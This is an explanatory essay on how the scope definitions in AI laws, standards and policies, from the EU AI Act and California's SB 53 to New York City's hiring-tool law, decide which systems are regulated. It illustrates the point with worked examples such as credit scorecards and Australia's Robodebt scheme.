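# How definitions of AI decide which risks are governed

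## How does a definition decide which AI systems are overseen?

A scope definition is the wording in a law, technical standard or company policy that determines what its duties apply to. Legislatures now pass statutes on artificial intelligence (AI), the best known of which is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Standards bodies publish technical standards for AI, and the companies that build the most capable models write their own safety policies. A rule may require testing before release or a report after an accident, but an organisation owes that duty only if it or its product fits the scope definition.

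Changing one number in a definition can change which companies face a law's strictest requirements. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a statute on the most capable AI models. According to an analysis for a California Assembly (2025) committee, companies above both a revenue threshold and a computing-power threshold must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for each model they release. Companies above only the computing threshold must disclose less. To answer the bill's opponents, legislators raised the annual revenue that makes a company a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million, according to the same analysis. A company above the computing threshold that earns $200 million a year would have faced the strictest requirements under the earlier wording but does not under the later one, even though its model poses the same risks.

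Schuett (*Defining the scope of AI regulations*, 2019) splits the scope of a law into what it regulates, whom, where and when. The "what" is unusually hard to define for AI, because people use the term both for programs that play games and for programs that diagnose eye disease.

### One product, taken apart

An online furniture shop might have a chat assistant that answers questions about deliveries and, since its last upgrade, also issues refunds. Customers see a text box, but the system behind it has several layers, and different rules apply to different layers.

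The core is an AI model that a large developer trained and the shop rents. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, proposes a narrow definition of a model as its trained parameters and its architecture. The parameters, often called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture is the plan of calculation that uses them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training took.

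Suppose the shop now trains the model further on its old customer conversations. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually needs far less compute than the original training. One common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and does nothing by itself.

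Other layers hold no trained parameters. The shop writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. It also connects a database of return policies, sets the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, and builds the chat window. The model and these additions together make up an AI system. Filters are harder to classify. A list of banned words is clearly part of the system and not the model, but a trained filter has parameters too, and Sun and colleagues count it as part of the model only in some cases.

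To handle refunds, the assistant needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools (here, access to orders and payments), a memory and the chance to try again after an error. With the scaffold, the assistant can settle a complaint over several steps, choosing an action at each one, which makes it an agent. It is also a wrapper, meaning a product built on a model that another company trained and supplies. Under EU law, the shop is a deployer if it only uses the system professionally, and a provider if it develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

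Companies do not consistently distinguish between "model" and "system". OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering.

Sun and colleagues examine two disputes in which the layers mattered. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that the app's own components had drawn out the output. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Those remedies changed the service, but the data may have remained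 embedded in the model.

### The parts of a scope definition

Every scope definition specifies the kind of thing a rule covers. The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of high-risk systems and providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies above a certain size. Rules on incident reporting cover events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises legislators to start such rules with a narrow set of harms, because some reporting schemes in other fields collected so much that the useful reports were hard to find.

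A definition also sets a test that the object must meet. Schuett sorts tests by how developers make a system (for example, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards), what people use it for (such as facial recognition by the police) and what it can do (such as manipulate physical objects). Bommasani and colleagues focus on thresholds, which compare a number with a fixed value. The number may be a company's head count, the compute used for training, a model's score on an evaluation of dangerous skills, or a measure of effect such as how many people use the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and US state laws on frontier models set the threshold at 10^26.

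The measures used to decide which models are covered become available at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can measure a model's skills only once the model exists, and its effects only after release. Some tests therefore cannot trigger some duties. For example, a developer cannot comply with a duty about choosing training data if the model first comes into scope through a count of users taken long after release. Compute is popular partly because developers know it early. Bommasani and colleagues still advise against using it alone, since it is a poor guide to how a model spreads through the economy, and they are less favorable to company size. A size test could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built an influential model, yet cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying AI out. SB 53 pairs revenue with compute, which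 avoids covering the huge firm but can still miss the small company.

A law can also exclude some systems that meet its definition of AI. The AI Act does not apply to systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. South Korea's AI statute has a similar exclusion, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a presidential decree determines what it covers. The executive can therefore change the exclusion's scope without a new act of parliament.

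Often the organisation that would have to comply decides whether its own system meets the definition, which is called self-classification. Under the AI Act, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the regulator may include models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their number of business users. Whether outsiders can check a company's answer depends on what the definition measures. They can rerun an evaluation of a model's skills, but they need access to the computing facilities to verify training compute, and they may be unable to observe the size of the training data.

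### Why definitions cover too much and too little

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that carry the risk the rule is meant to address. The same definition can be both. Schuett considers a definition of AI as a machine able to achieve goals. It covers a program that plays games, which doesn't need regulating, but leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal.

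An early complaint against the AI Act was that its definition of AI covered too much. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, defined AI as software that uses any technique on an attached list and generates outputs such as predictions or recommendations. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), researchers at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology called this too broad. They argued that AI overlaps with statistics and signal processing, and that nobody had ever tried to regulate signal processing so widely without regard to its use. Schuett's answer is that the word "AI" mattered little in the draft because almost all the duties depended on another list, of high-risk uses. A statistical program outside those uses met the definition but carried almost no duties. That seems right about the burden, but it doesn't help a firm whose simple statistical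 tool does serve a listed use. Schuett himself thought the draft should have treated such a tool differently from one that learns from labelled examples.

Schuett prefers to combine several elements. A rule might cover only systems that perform facial recognition, are used for law enforcement, and are based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each element excludes some harmless systems but also creates a gap. For example, the rule would not cover police software that learned to recognise faces by another method.

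Instead of relying on a definition, a rule could have an official judge every system by its actual risk. In theory, this would misclassify fewer systems, but developers could not tell beforehand whether the rule applied to them, and the official would have to examine every system. Such uncertainty can also be a legal problem. The EU's highest court requires that people can know precisely what a rule obliges them to do, and US courts can strike down a statute so vague that ordinary readers must guess at its meaning.

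Regulators also use thresholds to limit the cost of regulation. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, regardless of how well they treat their workers. The Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, although a bank just below that threshold is almost as dangerous. Risk mostly increases gradually, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but a threshold changes the rules at a single point.

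American courts give legislatures a lot of freedom to decide what a law covers. In *FCC v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that regulated cable television facilities but exempted those that served commonly owned buildings without using public rights-of-way. The Court reasoned that a legislature has to draw its line somewhere and may address a problem in stages. EU law is stricter in principle, since EU measures must not go further than their purpose requires.

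A definition that was sensible when legislators wrote it can also become outdated. The Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) accept that some threshold is necessary and that any threshold will become obsolete, and conclude that legislators should make definitions quick and easy to update. The final version of California's SB 53 is harder to update than an earlier one, which would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final bill has the state's technology department send the legislature an annual report with recommendations, so the definition changes only if legislators act.

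### Five ways of bringing a model into scope

How governments draw these lines in practice is easier to see since August 2026, when Schwab and colleagues published a survey of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models. The sample includes the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, and leaves out the United States and China. They collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a close relative such as "generative AI", and coded each definition by how it brings a model or system into scope:

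- by written description, so that anything matching the words is in;
- by capability, which in this coding means crossing a numerical threshold such as training compute or parameter count;
- by context of use, which looks at how or where somebody deploys the model;
- by designation, when a public authority formally names the system;
- by output, meaning the kind of content that the system produces.

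One definition can combine several of these. The label "capability" is imprecise when applied to training compute, which measures what went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition of AI; Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have none. Fifteen of the seventeen rely on a written description, on the kind of output, or on both. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold and a power of designation, and South Korea also adds a test based on use. The sample is not random, so these shares can't be generalized to the rest of the world. The coding scheme also borrows from the EU's AI Act, which biases the comparison of how complete the definitions are in the EU's favor.

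The criterion a definition uses affects which AI systems are overseen. Singapore's framework for generative AI goes by output alone, so it covers a small image generator but not a broadly capable model that generates no content. Compute thresholds are easier to compare, but they also differ between jurisdictions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold but below Korea's, which is 10^26. Even above that threshold, Korea's definition covers a model only if it also meets a state-of-the-art test and a severity test.

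Most of these definitions appear in non-binding texts, where little depends on them. In the survey, five of the twenty binding instruments define the class of AI in question, compared with nearly half of the guidelines, strategies and other non-binding texts.

### Six test systems

Six imaginary systems make it possible to compare scope definitions on the same cases.

- **A** is a benefits calculator. Officials wrote its rules by hand, and it applies them to a claimant's income and household size.
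- **B** is a credit score from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It estimates the probability of default as p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ. Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of missed payments, and each b is a weight estimated from the records of past borrowers.
- **C** is a résumé ranker built with machine learning. It scores job applicants, and a recruiter reviews the scores.
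- **D** is an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, after another company has fine-tuned it.
- **E** is a coding agent. Its maker wrote the scaffold, and the agent calls another company's model over the internet.
- **F** is a very large model that its developer has not released and uses inside the company.

Three simple tests already sort them differently.

| System | Learned from data? | Feeds a decision about a person? | More than 10^26 FLOP of training? |
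|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model inside |
| D | Yes | Depends on the use | Depends on the original model |
| E | Yes | No | Depends on the supplier's model |
| F | Yes | No | Possibly |

For D and E, the last column also depends on whether the original developer's compute counts when a rule is applied to the company that built on top. C may not belong in the middle column if the rule covers only software that decides without a human. F can meet any compute threshold and still face no requirements under a rule whose duties begin at release.

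## What do general definitions of AI leave out?

System A, the benefits calculator, and System B, the credit score, are hard cases for any general definition of AI. Both affect people's money, but A only applies rules that officials wrote, and B relies on a statistical method that banks used long before anyone proposed an AI law. Whether they count as AI depends on a few words in the definition, and those words have changed since 2019.

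### Six versions of one definition

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, issued the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The standard is not binding, but its definition of an AI system became the model for many others. The original wording covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives" and so influences its surroundings. Under this wording, systems could vary in autonomy and did not have to learn or reason, so the definition could cover a spreadsheet that tells a manager which unpaid invoices to chase.

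The US Congress adopted almost the same sentence as the OECD's 2019 text in 15 U.S.C. 9401 of the U.S. Code (2024), part of a chapter on federal AI research and education. Congress left out autonomy and added a description of how AI works, which appears in full in the *Glossary of Terms* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency. In this description, an AI system takes in information about its surroundings, builds a model from it by automated analysis, and uses "model inference" to work out possible answers or actions. The statute is as broad as the OECD's text if this only describes typical systems, but if it is a requirement, the statute excludes programs without such a model.

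The definition in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is broader still. It covers any engineered system that generates outputs for human-defined objectives, and it leaves out inference, autonomy and adaptiveness. A note adds that the system "can" use techniques related to artificial intelligence, but the standard defines artificial intelligence as research and development on AI systems, so the definition is circular. European standards bodies adopted the standard unchanged in 2023, so Europe has one definition in its AI vocabulary and another in its AI Act. ISO (2022) lists two amendments to the standard as under development.

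The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined the OECD and ISO/IEC definitions in its voluntary risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*. The resulting definition keeps the reference to varying autonomy but drops "human-defined", so it covers systems with any set of objectives.

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of AI, partly to make clear that it applied to generative AI. The revision allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit", added "content" to the list of outputs, and required that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU copied this closely in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. The EU's main change was to move autonomy and adaptiveness, which the OECD mentions in a separate sentence, into the definition itself.

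| Definition | Objectives | Inference | Autonomy | Adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Absent | Varies | Absent |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Human-defined | In the descriptive sentence | Absent | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Human-defined | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| NIST framework | Any given set | Absent | Varies | Absent |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Required | Varies | Varies |
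| EU AI Act | Explicit or implicit | Required | Some required | Optional |

Removing "human-defined" admits systems with goals that nobody wrote down, such as goals that emerge from training data. This probably widens the scope only slightly, because the OECD holds in a separate explanation that people can always trace a system's objectives, even implicit ones, back to a human who started its development. The newer wording does make clear that the definition covers an agent that sets its own sub-goals. The 2019 list of outputs, which the US statute still uses, names only predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it is unclear whether it covers a system that writes text or draws pictures. The revision added "content" to cover these systems and used the words "such as" to leave the list open to other outputs. Inference is the only addition that clearly removes systems from scope.

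The US government has since changed its name for the technology but not the legal definition. An executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Existing legal definitions stay in force for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc (*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Some agencies were still using "AI" in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Superintelligence usually means an intellect beyond human abilities, and a legal definition in that sense would leave out A, B and most of what the statute now covers.

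### The EU definition, element by element

The wording matters most in the EU, where the AI Act's bans and its rules for high-risk systems apply only to tools that count as AI systems. Breaking the bans can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, as the law-firm blog Data Protection Report notes. To help companies decide whether a tool counts, the European Commission released its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) in February and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They divide the definition into seven elements, six of which exclude very little.

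A system must be *machine-based*, which includes quantum computers and even biological tissue that computes. It must also have some *autonomy*, but the Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program passes if it works out the result itself, even when a clerk types in every figure. The Commission also requires that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified" the output. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) finds this requirement ambiguous. If it rules out programs that follow hand-written rules, the autonomy requirement largely duplicates the inference requirement. If it doesn't, autonomy means little more than automation, which ordinary software also has.

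*Adaptiveness* means that a system keeps learning in use and changes its behaviour. Under the Act, a system "may" do this, so a model whose weights stay fixed after release still qualifies as AI. *Objectives* can be explicit, such as a quantity that the software minimises, or implicit in the training data. The Commission distinguishes them from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. For example, an office assistant's objective might be to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department. Intended purpose helps decide whether a system is high-risk, but not whether it is AI.

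The *outputs* are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A ranking from system C, the résumé tool, is a recommendation if a recruiter evaluates it and a decision if software applies it automatically, so C meets this part of the definition either way. Finally, the outputs must be able to *influence physical or virtual environments*. Moving a robot arm or changing a flow of data is enough.

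The remaining element is *inference*, which the Commission places mainly in the phase when developers build the system. Because an element need not be present throughout a system's life, a program that learned from data once and has applied a fixed formula ever since can still count as AI. B seems to qualify, since its weights come from the records of past borrowers.

The Act's recital 12, an explanatory passage that helps readers interpret the definition, lists machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as two families of techniques that enable inference. The Commission's examples of the second include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which used rules encoding doctors' knowledge to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Yet the same recital excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", even though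 humans also wrote the rules of the diagnostic systems. Data Protection Report criticizes the guidelines for repeating and magnifying this contradiction, apparently counting complex human rules as AI and basic ones as ordinary software without drawing a line between them.

One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the person who wrote the rules also set the steps to each answer. System A works through a fixed calculation, while an expert system can chain facts and rules in an order that nobody planned. That distinction would explain recital 12, but it doesn't fit all the examples that the Commission then excludes.

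### Four groups that the Commission excludes

The Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output.

**Mathematical optimisation.** Some software uses machine learning to speed up an established calculation. A weather model, for instance, can use a learned component in place of a slow simulation of clouds, and a satellite operator can use a system that predicts network traffic to allocate bandwidth. The Commission excludes both systems, although they learn from data, because the learning improves computing performance without changing how the system makes decisions. It adds that a method's long and established use may indicate that it is only basic data processing.

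**Basic data processing** programs follow fixed instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples include a database query for last month's customers and a sales dashboard that displays totals and trends without recommending which products to promote.

**Classical heuristics.** A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example of an excluded system is a chess program that uses minimax. It looks ahead through possible moves, assuming the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. The OECD interprets nearly the same sentence but treats a very similar program as AI. It describes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as capable of complex reasoning. According to the OECD, engineers gave Deep Blue the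 rules for legal moves, but its good moves came from its ability to reason about how the game might continue. The classification matters little for chess programs, but similar search methods can also schedule shifts or allocate hospital beds.

The Commission excludes simple prediction systems, whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Such a system might forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, or estimate how long a customer's repair will take by averaging past repairs. The Commission accepts that these systems may technically use machine learning, but excludes them because of how they perform. Taken literally, this would exclude a neural network that predicts no better than an average. Performance is an odd reason for exemption, because a poor predictor can do more harm than a good one to the people it is used to assess. Schuett's example of a self-driving car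 raises the same problem, since the car falls outside a definition of AI because it fails at its goal.

### Is logistic regression AI?

The most contested sentence in the guidelines concerns regression, the method behind system B. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and lenders commonly use logistic regression for it. If regression is not AI, many scoring systems fall outside the Act. Data Protection Report predicted that the financial services industry would welcome that result and noted that insurers use the same methods to underwrite life and health policies.

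Legislators changed their approach to the question twice while drafting the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal included statistical methods in its list of AI techniques. According to Poretschkin, a compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, then removed the list but named logistic regression as an example of machine learning in a recital. The final Act names no techniques in its definition, and recital 12 mentions only the two broad families. During the consultation on the guidelines, industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI.

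The Commission's answer can be read in two ways. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that "accelerate and approximate" well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This may exclude regression models themselves, or regression may only be an example of the established methods, in which case the exclusion covers tools that speed it up but not a credit score that uses it.

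The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, takes the narrower view of the exclusion. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) relies on a later paragraph, in which the Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a system compute better from adjustments to its "decision making models". ICCL argues that using logistic regression to decide who may receive public benefits involves the second kind of adjustment, so it stays in scope. ICCL also finds a conflict with recital 12. Under the recital, the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing, but the Commission describes models that can infer and are still basic data processing. ICCL calls the Commission's appeal to a method's long use "bizarre", since the age of a method has no bearing on whether it infers.

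ICCL's reading fits the Commission's examples of the weather model and the satellite, which both concern faster or more efficient computation. It fits less well with the explanation that "those models have the capacity to infer", which seems to describe regression models themselves. The Commission did not clear this up in the version it adopted in July 2025, which still contains the sentences that ICCL had criticised in February.

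Poretschkin adds a technical objection. Developers fit a regression by minimising a measure of error, which is a form of mathematical optimisation, but they fit other machine-learning models in the same way. If that were enough for exclusion, little would remain of machine learning as a category of AI. To make the question more precise, Poretschkin sorts systems by how much the data shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs:

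- **Level 0:** humans specify the whole rule. System A is here.
- **Level 1:** humans choose the form of the rule and data set its numbers, as in ordinary logistic regression.
- **Level 2:** data also select among options that humans listed in advance, such as which variables to include.
- **Level 3:** data build the structure of the rule. A decision tree does this explicitly (3a), while methods that compare new cases with similar old ones do it implicitly (3b).
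- **Level 4:** data also determine the features that the system works with, as in neural networks.

On this analysis, the Act clearly excludes Level 0 and clearly covers Levels 3 and 4. Whether it covers Levels 1 and 2 remains unclear, although the guidelines can be read as excluding Level 1.

To see where real scoring methods fall, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers. Each scorecard divides variables such as monthly income into bands and assigns points to each band. Both use logistic regression to set the points, but they differ in who chose the bands and variables.

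For the first scorecard, an algorithm chose the bands. It measured how mixed a group of borrowers X was by its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), where p(y) is the share of borrowers with outcome y, either default or repayment. Entropy is zero when everyone in the group has the same outcome and highest when the two are evenly mixed. For each possible boundary s, which would split X into groups R₁ and R₂, the algorithm calculated the information gain:

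IG(s) = H(X) − (|R₁|/|X|) H(R₁) − (|R₂|/|X|) H(R₂)

The software chose the boundary with the largest gain, then repeated the process within each new group, under limits that people had set, such as a minimum band size. It also picked the variables one at a time, keeping each only if it improved a measure of accuracy by at least 0.002. For the second scorecard, people studied tables of default rates and set the boundaries by hand, often at round numbers such as an income of 5,000 a month. They also chose the variables, using a fixed cut-off for predictive value.

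The first scorecard reaches Level 3a because its bands come from a decision tree, while the second stays at Level 1. Yet they score applicants in almost the same way. Both put people with two or more payments that were 30 to 59 days late into a single band. Defaulters were about 6.7 times as likely as good payers to be in this band. Its "weight of evidence", ln(share of good payers in the band / share of defaulters in the band), is −1.895 in both scorecards. The first scorecard deducts 28 points for it and the second deducts 29. Given one random defaulter and one random good payer, the first ranks the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time and the second does so 85.0% of the time.

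One of these nearly identical scorecards is AI under the Act and the other may not be. An applicant who saw both could hardly tell which was which, and a regulator would need the development records. The first scorecard stays at Level 3a if an analyst makes small changes, such as merging two similar bands, but loses that level if people replace the algorithm's boundaries with their own. These classifications depend on Poretschkin's rule that the most data-driven step sets the level for the whole workflow. The rule seems sensible, but the guidelines do not state it. Without a rule like this, anyone who looked only at the final regression would put both scorecards at the same level.

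### Systems A and B under each definition

| Definition | A: hand-written benefits rules | B: logistic regression credit score |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Covered | Covered |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Covered only if the sentence on models is descriptive | Covered |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Covered | Covered |
| NIST framework | Covered | Covered |
| OECD, 2023 | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act | Probably not covered | Disputed |

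The broad definitions cover A because it produces decisions for objectives that humans set, and they would cover much other office software for the same reason. This breadth has few consequences, since the NIST framework is voluntary, the ISO/IEC standard is a vocabulary, and the US definition mostly supports research programmes. A legislature that attaches fines to the definition has a reason to narrow it.

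For most software, the EU's narrower wording makes no practical difference either. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because they have no banned, high-risk or otherwise regulated use. This supports Schuett's point that the list of uses mattered more than the word "AI". Data Protection Report similarly advises companies to check whether a use is banned or listed before asking whether the tool is AI. But A and B both have listed uses, since the high-risk list includes eligibility for essential public benefits as well as creditworthiness. For them, the definition of AI can determine whether the high-risk rules apply.

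### Robodebt

An Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt shows how much harm a system like A can do. From 2015 the government used automated data-matching to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The system compared the fortnightly income that recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient gave no further evidence, it divided the tax figure evenly across the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year.

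Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she reported nothing. The system calculates that she was overpaid, and the government demands the money back. She may have to find payslips that are several years old to disprove the debt.

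Australia's Federal Court found in 2021, when it approved a settlement, that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

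Australia had no AI statute at the time, so no legal definition of AI excluded Robodebt. But a definition based on inference probably would have. The scheme's central step was a division that officials had specified in advance, which puts it at Poretschkin's Level 0. The EU guidelines would probably exclude it even though estimating fortnightly income from annual income could be called inference in the everyday sense, because the Commission also excludes systems that merely estimate by taking an average.

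One argument for leaving out systems that run on hand-written rules is that anyone who can read the rules can check them. Many of the AI Act's duties also address problems with learned models, such as flawed training data and outputs that are hard to explain. Robodebt had no training data, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show its error.

Defenders of narrow definitions can add that other law already governs these systems. The OECD's recommendation recognises that existing rules on human rights, consumer protection and personal data apply to AI, though some may need reassessment. EU data protection law restricts certain fully automated decisions about people, whatever technique produces them. Lenders must also satisfy banking supervisors. Poretschkin describes scorecard development as a process with documentation, formal approval and periodic review, so B would still be supervised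 if the AI Act left it out.

Robodebt only partly supports this reply. Social security law did apply, and the scheme broke it. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the government did not concede this in court until November 2019, after more than four years of debt notices. People who received unlawful demands had to contest them individually, often without knowing how the system had calculated the debt. Duties that apply before a system goes into use could have exposed the problem sooner, although officials who disregarded their lawyers' advice might also have disregarded a risk assessment. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Both proposals concern automation, so they would cover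 a system like A whether or not it infers anything.

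## What happens when a human reviews the output?

A law on automation can regulate software that makes or shapes decisions about people, often called an automated decision system. It is hard to specify how much of the decision the software has to take over before the law applies.

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and system C, the résumé ranker, scores each one. The recruiter might read only the 40 applications with the highest scores, read all 400 with the scores beside them, or approve C's shortlist without reading any applications. C is the same program with the same biases each time, but many definitions cover it in only some of these cases.

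The narrowest definitions cover only software that decides with no real human involvement. Others cover software whose output outweighs everything else the human considers, or is a substantial factor in the decision. The broadest cover any software that assists a decision, which is roughly the wording behind California's inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies. Narrow definitions are sensible in that a person who looks at the whole case can catch the software's mistakes, and discrimination law already applies to that person's choice. But it is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer thinks about each case or approves whatever the software proposes.

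The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about the data protection rules on fully automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a bank employee's formal approval did not exempt the score from the rules.

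### New York City's test for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial decision-making software. It applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people. An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, and fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

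The auditor's main job is to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio. In US discrimination cases, a common rule of thumb is that a ratio below 0.8 needs a closer look.

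The statutory definition, in the New York City Administrative Code, covers a computational process that derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, produces a simple output such as a score, and is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On a natural reading, those words cover C in most offices, because a score that a recruiter consults on every applicant substantially assists the decision.

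The department's rule gives the phrase a narrower meaning. A tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in another way, including by a human.

The second condition depends on how the score's weight compares with the weight of each other criterion, and it sets no minimum. The condition is not met if an employer gives C's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, but it is met if the score has 21% and four other criteria have a little under 20% each, even though C then has about half as much influence as in the first case. The test is also hard to apply to a recruiter who reads a file and forms an overall impression, because nobody has assigned weights.

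Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, noted that employers could apparently use a tool without an audit if its output fell outside the three circumstances. Before the rule was final, Sanford Heisler Sharp, a firm that represents workers, had warned that employers would describe any use of a tool as part of a holistic inquiry in which no factor dominates, and that the exceptions could "swallow" the law (*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, 2023). The firm also pointed out that the department had cut "or modify" from an earlier draft, which had covered outputs used to "overrule or modify" a conclusion.

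The US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to narrow the definition further by deleting the second and third conditions, which would have left only tools that employers rely on exclusively. It argued that AI helps employers avoid their own unconscious bias, and that the rules would reduce the number of candidates a business could consider during a labor shortage. The department rejected both sides' requests and kept all three conditions.

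The final rule widened another part of the definition, so a tool now meets the technical requirement if a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and how much each one matters. That would cover a logistic regression but not a points scheme that a personnel office wrote by hand. New York therefore avoids the EU's dispute over regression but still leaves out systems built like A.

Under the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers screening at any stage, not only the final decision. If C reduces 400 applications to 40 and nobody reads the rest, its score is the sole basis for 360 rejections, and the employer needs an audit even though people choose the hire. The employer does not need an audit if the recruiter reads all 400 and gives the score the same weight as experience and the cover letter. The law also does not apply when an employer uses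 such a tool to search a résumé bank for people to contact, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

### Why researchers could not count violations

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators from Cornell University checked employers' compliance with the law in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to half an hour per employer searching websites and job listings as an applicant might. Of 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice. Even among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

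These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way the rule does not cover. It may also have put the audit somewhere hard to find, be waiting for an auditor, not know about the law, or be hiding a bad result. Employers may have emailed notices, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. The researchers call this "null compliance": outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that don't, because they do not know which employers the law covers.

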